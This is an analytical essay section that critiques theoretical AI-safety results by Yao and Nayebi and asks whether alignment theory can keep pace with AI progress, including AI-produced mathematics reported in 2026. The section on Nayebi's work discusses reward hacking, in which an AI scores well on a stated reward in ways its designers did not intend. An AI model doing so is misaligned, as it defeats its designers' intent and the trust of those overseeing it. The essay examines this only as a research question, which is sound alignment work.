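*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the much larger claim that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible, and presents five groups of results in support. Yao assumes that a safe system must not cause a catastrophe on any input, that capable networks can represent any yes-or-no function on a large set of inputs, and that society tolerates less error as AI becomes more powerful.

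The soundest of them is about computing time. Given a logical formula with m true-or-false variables, one can build a system that takes a combination of values as input and behaves safely exactly when the formula is true for those values. The system is safe on all inputs only if the formula is true for every combination. Checking this is coNP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The reduction is correct, and similar results explain why neural network verifiers sometimes have to split a problem into trillions of cases.

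The proof covers tolerated error rates below 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of input bits. Yao concludes that a tolerance of one in a billion is in the hard region for any sufficiently complex system, but the formula implies the reverse. One in a billion is below 2⁻ᵐ only if m is at most 29. A system with 29 input bits has about 540 million possible inputs, and a computer can check them all. With 1,000 input bits, the theorem covers only tolerances below about one in 10³⁰¹. Testers could establish an error rate of one in a billion with three billion random trials, if they can draw realistic inputs and recognise failures.

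Yao's geometric result is that safe networks have "measure zero". This would mean that they take up no volume among all possible settings of the weights, as a line takes up no area in a plane, so a random setting would never be safe. The proof starts with a safe network and changes its weights until its safety margin falls below the required level. But if the margin starts above that level, all changes smaller than a certain size leave the network safe. The network is then surrounded by other safe ones, which together take up some volume.

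A network with a single weight shows that the safe set can have positive volume. If the output is wx, with x between −1 and 1, and any output above 1 is unsafe, then every w between −0.9 and 0.9 is safe, even if x reaches 1.1 or −1.1. These values of w form an interval of length 1.8. In Yao's simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) fell below the chosen hazard threshold. Such policies are rare, but if they had zero volume, the sample would almost certainly have contained none. Two further results, that training almost never reaches a safe network and that finite data cannot guarantee one, depend on the safe set having zero volume, so they lose their main support.

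Yao also counts functions. If only one yes-or-no function of ten bits is safe, it is one of about 10³⁰⁸. The same count applies to any exact requirement. Programs that add correctly are a tiny fraction of all possible programs, but every pocket calculator has one because engineers do not choose programs at random.

Yao presents an argument called the Enumeration Paradox before the theorems. Yao argues that people use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules of good behaviour, but that teaching a rule would take examples of every case, which requires the list. Learning theory contradicts the claim that teaching a rule takes examples of every case. The learner that chose among 1,024 hypotheses needed only 1,384 examples to reach an error rate of 1% with high confidence, however many possible questions there were. Yao's argument does show that a guarantee for every possible case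 needs more than examples.

### The cost of agreement

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how long people and AI systems take to align when the AI is already capable enough to collaborate. The setting has N agents, including the humans, and M objectives. The agents exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates for every objective differ by at most ε.

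Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, the agents must exchange a number of bits on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε)

If people care about M quantities, and knowing one reveals nothing about the others, an AI needs about 10 bits of information for each to estimate it to within one part in a thousand. The total is therefore about 10 × M bits, and no protocol can avoid this.

Nayebi concludes from the lower bound that aligning AI with all human values is intractable. The bound supports this only if M, the number of objectives, is astronomically large. With 1,000 objectives, 100 agents and an ε of 0.001, the formula gives about 100 million bits, or 12 megabytes, apart from an unspecified constant. A language model is trained on far more data than that. Text that people have already written is a readily available source of the bits the theorem requires. Human values may also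 overlap, so that learning some of them would reduce the number of bits needed to learn the others.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), the published version, adds that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" when the space of possible situations is large and the agents see only a finite sample. Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated reward in a way the designers did not want. It happens because a finite sample contains too few of the rare situations where a mistake is very harmful. If there are a trillion equally likely situations and the agents see a billion, they have seen at most 0.1% of them.

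Poor coverage leads to reward hacking only if what the agents learned from the sample doesn't apply to the remaining situations. That may well be true of some rare situations, but "inevitable" is too strong when a simple rule covers every situation. Nayebi advises directing oversight at the situations that matter most for safety instead of spreading it evenly. A verifier can help there, because a proof about a range of states, like the one for the reservoir, covers the rare states as well as the common ones.

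## Is the theory too slow to keep pace with practice?

A proof that a system is benign protects people only if it applies to the kind of system developers build and researchers complete it before release. Someone who accepts every theorem proved so far can still object that the theory will come too late, or that it will describe systems nobody uses.

A commenter on Dewey's 2017 assessment wrote that "theory is behind empiricism, and the gap is likely to grow", and gave this as the main reason to doubt that theory would be useful. In her 2023 update, Kosoy was fairly optimistic that her agenda would lead to a solution, but found it "much harder to say whether the solution will arrive in time". She thought that progress had been good for the hours invested and that no obstacle had cast doubt on the whole project, but that most of the work still lay ahead.

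The deadline depends on what the theory is for. A theory of how to design an AI must be ready before developers choose a design, and Soares expected that ways of keeping a system's reasoning directed at the right problems would be especially hard to improvise late in development. A method for checking trained networks can come later, as long as it is ready before release. The same is true of a gatekeeper that checks each action, because it doesn't depend on how the AI works. The objection is therefore most serious for HRAD and Kosoy's Plan A. Dewey's 10% credence that HRAD would be very helpful assumed a mature theory. If the theory has a one in five chance of maturing in time, that figure falls to 2%.

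### The pace so far

The main results about ideal and learning agents came years apart, and each left out something that a proof about a real system would need:

| Year | Result | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Solomonoff's bound on prediction errors | A version that a computer can run |
| 2000 | AIXI | A good prior, and an agent that is part of its world |
| 2016 | Logical induction | Guarantees for finite time, and a way to choose actions |
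| 2019 | Kosoy's regret bound for environments with traps | Advisors who make mistakes, and environments outside the hypothesis class |
| 2024 | Kosoy's regret bounds for bandits with open hypotheses | An efficient algorithm |
| 2026 | Kosoy and Pathak's efficient algorithm for a special case | Environments with lasting states, including traps |

The last two rows are two years apart, and they still concern a problem much simpler than anything a chatbot does. Practice moved faster. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, and in 2026 another of its models improved the theorem in the last row.

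Few people work on the theory. A survey of AI safety research lists 65 papers in nine areas of theory, with six under Kosoy's agenda, ten under agent foundations and four under tiling agents. Kosoy said after her 2023 update that she still had more problems ready than researchers to work on them, and that the bottleneck was the number of competent researchers. The slow pace is therefore partly due to a lack of researchers, which could improve, but new ones take time to train. One online advocate of proving safety theorems had put that work aside to study more mathematics first.

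MIRI moved from this research to outreach and policy because it thought too little time remained. MIRI could be wrong about how soon dangerous systems will arrive, but its move is still notable evidence that the theory is too slow, because MIRI had argued for years that the theory was necessary.

Progress in mathematics gives a rough idea of how fast AI is improving at the theorists' own kind of work. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presented ten AI results and reported that the company had announced one in May, a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 problems. These figures count only what one company chose to publish, so they don't measure a steady rate of improvement, but the contrast with the table above is large.

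Practice has often run ahead of theory without disaster. In an online discussion of safety theorems, one sceptic noted that people gambled for millennia before probability theory existed, and that central banks are centuries older than macroeconomics. As a counterexample, the sceptic noted that Gödel, Church and Turing worked out the theory of computation decades before modern processors were built. This history is only mildly reassuring for AI, because gamblers and bankers could learn from their losses, while the first serious failure of an AI may be irreversible.

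### Help from an unfinished theory

Defenders reply that theory can be useful before it is complete. Marcus Ogren, who is married to Kosoy, thinks her main plan is what a competent civilisation would do, but he considers less ambitious benefits far more likely. The theory could reveal pitfalls nobody had noticed, and developers could use parts of Kosoy's proposals without waiting for the rest.

Cohen and colleagues' work on imitation penalties supports this. They warned about a method that AI companies use now, and they did not need a finished theory of alignment to do so. But their warning came before a practical remedy.

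This may be typical, because a theorist can refute a proposed shortcut with one counterexample, while a guarantee needs a realistic assumption, an exact description of the system and a suitable property to prove. The commenter who expected the gap to grow also predicted that HRAD would produce mostly negative results, like the discovery that AIXI depends heavily on its prior. Such results can prevent mistakes if developers act on them, but together they do not prove that a system is benign. Proving that an agent avoids every trap does not make it even partly benign if its reward is wrong.

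Partial results would be most valuable if AI developed gradually, because developers would have time to combine them with experiments. People would most need a complete theory after a sudden jump in AI's abilities, when they would have the least time to finish it.

### Buying time

A slowdown in AI development would give theorists more time. Suppose, for illustration, that the theory needs another 20 years at its present pace and the systems it is meant to make safe are 10 years away. A 10-year pause in AI development would close the gap. Doubling the number of theorists would also close it, if the new ones were as productive and the work could be divided.

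But a slowdown helps only if the theory is possible. If Byrnes is right that human-level learning algorithms with strong guarantees may not exist, theorists could spend the extra decade without finding one. A slowdown would also have to restrain developers without stopping theorists. That seems feasible, since theorists need no new training runs and existing AI models can help them with proofs.

Developers would still have to use the theory when it was ready. One participant in the discussion of Dewey's assessment hoped that HRAD could draw AI research away from opaque designs. Another expected safe designs to perform much worse than unsafe ones for the foreseeable future, so that developers using safe designs could compete only if they were already ahead.

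The sceptic about safety theorems gave an example from digital currencies. Ethereum, a platform for programs that handle money, grew quickly and suffered security failures that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A group that split from it built Cardano, which is easier to verify formally, but Cardano did not overtake Ethereum. The sceptic conceded that Ethereum's head start might explain this. If so, the example is better evidence that theory is too slow than that there is little demand for proofs.

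### Problems for automated researchers

AI companies hope that AI will do much of the research on alignment. A reader who reviewed Kosoy's 2023 update asked who was thinking about what these automated researchers should do, and suggested that they could work on her open problems. In 2017, the commenter who expected the gap to grow had already suggested that AI trained to reason like people, but not yet superintelligent, might make much more progress on HRAD than MIRI could.

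Readers' comments on the update give some idea of how this could work. One reader refuted Kosoy's conjecture that an ideal agent's behaviour determines its utility function. Another then argued that a different version of the conjecture also fails, because two utility functions that are not even locally equivalent can have the same best policy, which is to repeat one action for ever.

A reader also claimed to have a counterexample to Kosoy's statement that every computable utility function is continuous. She answered that the function in the example was not computable, since a program would have to read infinitely many observations to evaluate it. The reader agreed and gave a proof of her statement.

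Kosoy's problems are precise enough for people to find errors in them, and an AI could probably find many of these errors faster. But when a counterexample refutes a conjecture, several weaker versions may all be true, and someone has to decide which one still answers the theorists' original question about agents.

### Mathematics by machine

AI can now do much of the mathematics, which is the most direct reply to the objection. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems that each carry a $1 million prize, asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Formalising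 a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a program can check every step.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger release on 6 October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the manuscripts covered 372 problems. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. If all 372 were among those 4,000, about 9% of the problems led to a published result. Theorists who give a model a list of open questions can therefore expect many to go unanswered, although the rate for alignment theory could be quite different.

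Many of the results remain uncertain. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious. An independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the release did not endorse the findings.

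Mathematicians can now absorb such work only as fast as people can check it. An expert who needed a month for each manuscript would take 60 years to check them all. Formal proofs remove most of this labour, and AI can now produce them quickly. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* reports that two more results announced by OpenAI later in October had Lean versions one day after the model generated the proofs.

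One of these would disprove the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logical puzzles. Hundreds of papers rely on it. If the disproof holds, their theorems remain valid as conditional statements, but the condition they depend on is false. Proofs about AI that depend on unproved assumptions face the same risk, and producing mathematics faster could expose false assumptions sooner.

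The longest formal proof came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof has 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checkers. At 50 characters a line, it would fill about 850 megabytes, about a two-hundredth of the 175 gigabytes that Leike thought a theorem about GPT-3 would take up, but far more than anyone could read.

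Proofs about software could also benefit, because Lean can express what a program does as a mathematical statement. This makes it more plausible that an AI could supply proofs to a gatekeeper, as ARIA's programme envisaged. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a hopeful sign but doesn't test this directly, because a program that controls a machine may need a less ingenious proof and a much more complicated description of what it must do.

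### What faster proofs leave undone

Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* stresses that a person still has to check that this statement matches the real problem. When the article appeared in November, nobody outside Alpöge's team had reported doing this check for the Riemann hypothesis. James Maynard of Oxford was nonetheless 98 or 99% certain the proof was correct.

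A translation into Lean can also change an argument without anyone noticing. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the written one. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, the discrepancy was found only after two weeks of detailed checking, and OpenAI confirmed it. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Such a mismatch does no harm if people rely on the Lean version, but it would be dangerous if engineers trusted a written safety argument because of a formal proof of something else.

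Hansen also proves that no method can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text. He ranks problems by how many limits, taken one after another, a computer would need to solve them. The halting problem needs one. A computer can run a program for longer and longer, answering "never stops" until the program stops and "stops" from then on, so its answer is eventually right. No fixed number of limits is enough to resolve the ambiguities in mathematical writing. As with Rice's theorem, the lack of a general method doesn't prevent people from checking a particular translation, as Hansen did.

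The Yang–Mills problem, another of the seven, shows why the exact statement of a problem matters. The task is to give a rigorous foundation to a theory that physicists use to describe forces between particles. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory exists, which is part of the problem. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence. The official description of the problem excludes this form unless the proof also establishes further properties. If Woit is right, the proof could be correct without solving this part of the problem. He could make the objection because experts had written down in advance what would count as a solution, but nobody has written a comparable description of a benign AI.

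Cohen and Hutter's theorem about pessimistic agents becomes ambiguous in plain English. The sentence "a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause a catastrophe" could mean either of these:

- For every catastrophe E, there is a degree of pessimism β below 1 that keeps the risk under 1%.
- There is a degree of pessimism β below 1 that keeps the risk under 1% for every catastrophe E.

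Their bound gives only the first guarantee. With β = 0.99999999, the bound on the risk is about 1% for a catastrophe that takes 20 bits to describe, but it exceeds 100% for one that takes 30. A designer who wanted the second guarantee would get a false sense of security from a valid formal proof of the first.

The assumptions can fail too. Suppose training adjusts a single number x to reduce the loss x²/2, starting at x = 1. If x changes smoothly in the downhill direction, it approaches zero and never becomes negative, and Lean could verify a proof of this. But real training moves in steps, and with a step size of 1.5, the first step takes x to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. If negative values stand for a harmful system, training has produced the outcome that the theorem ruled out. More computing power for finding proofs would not reveal the error unless someone asked whether training is smooth.

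A commenter in the discussion of safety theorems thought that formulating the right theorem was probably harder than proving it. The field's history gives some support to this view. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but he and Leike didn't show until 2015 that every policy is. In logical induction, the decisive step was defining what it means to exploit a market, since the useful properties all follow from that definition.

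However, testing a definition is also mathematics. An AI could search for obviously bad policies that satisfy a proposed property, and might have found the problem with Pareto optimality within days. It might also propose definitions. According to Infobae, several mathematicians suspected that OpenAI's model had generated some of the questions it answered, because those questions were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not comment on this. Still, if an untrusted AI proposed a definition of benign behaviour, people would have to judge it, because a proof checker cannot verify that the definition describes what they want.

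The effect on the race can be calculated roughly. Let f be the share of theorists' work that consists of finding and checking proofs, and suppose AI makes this part s times faster. The time needed, as a fraction of the original time, is then

(1 − f) + f/s

In the earlier example, the theory needs 20 years and the systems are ten years away. If AI made proofs 100 times faster and AI development three times faster, the systems would arrive in 3.3 years. If proofs are half of the work on the theory, it would take 10.1 years and come nearly seven years too late. If they are 90% of the work, it would take 2.2 years and be ready in time. Nobody knows the true share, and it probably differs between problems, because an open question about regret bounds may already have an exact statement, while "benign" has no exact definition.

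The comparison also depends on whether skill in mathematics carries over to other work. Understanding AI considers the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Theorists would then get a lot of help before AI became dangerous in other ways. Yudkowsky had long regarded a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, and he compared the announcement to a private company revealing a huge stock of partly enriched uranium. Mathematical skill could also speed up AI development, since finding better ways to train a model is partly a mathematical problem.
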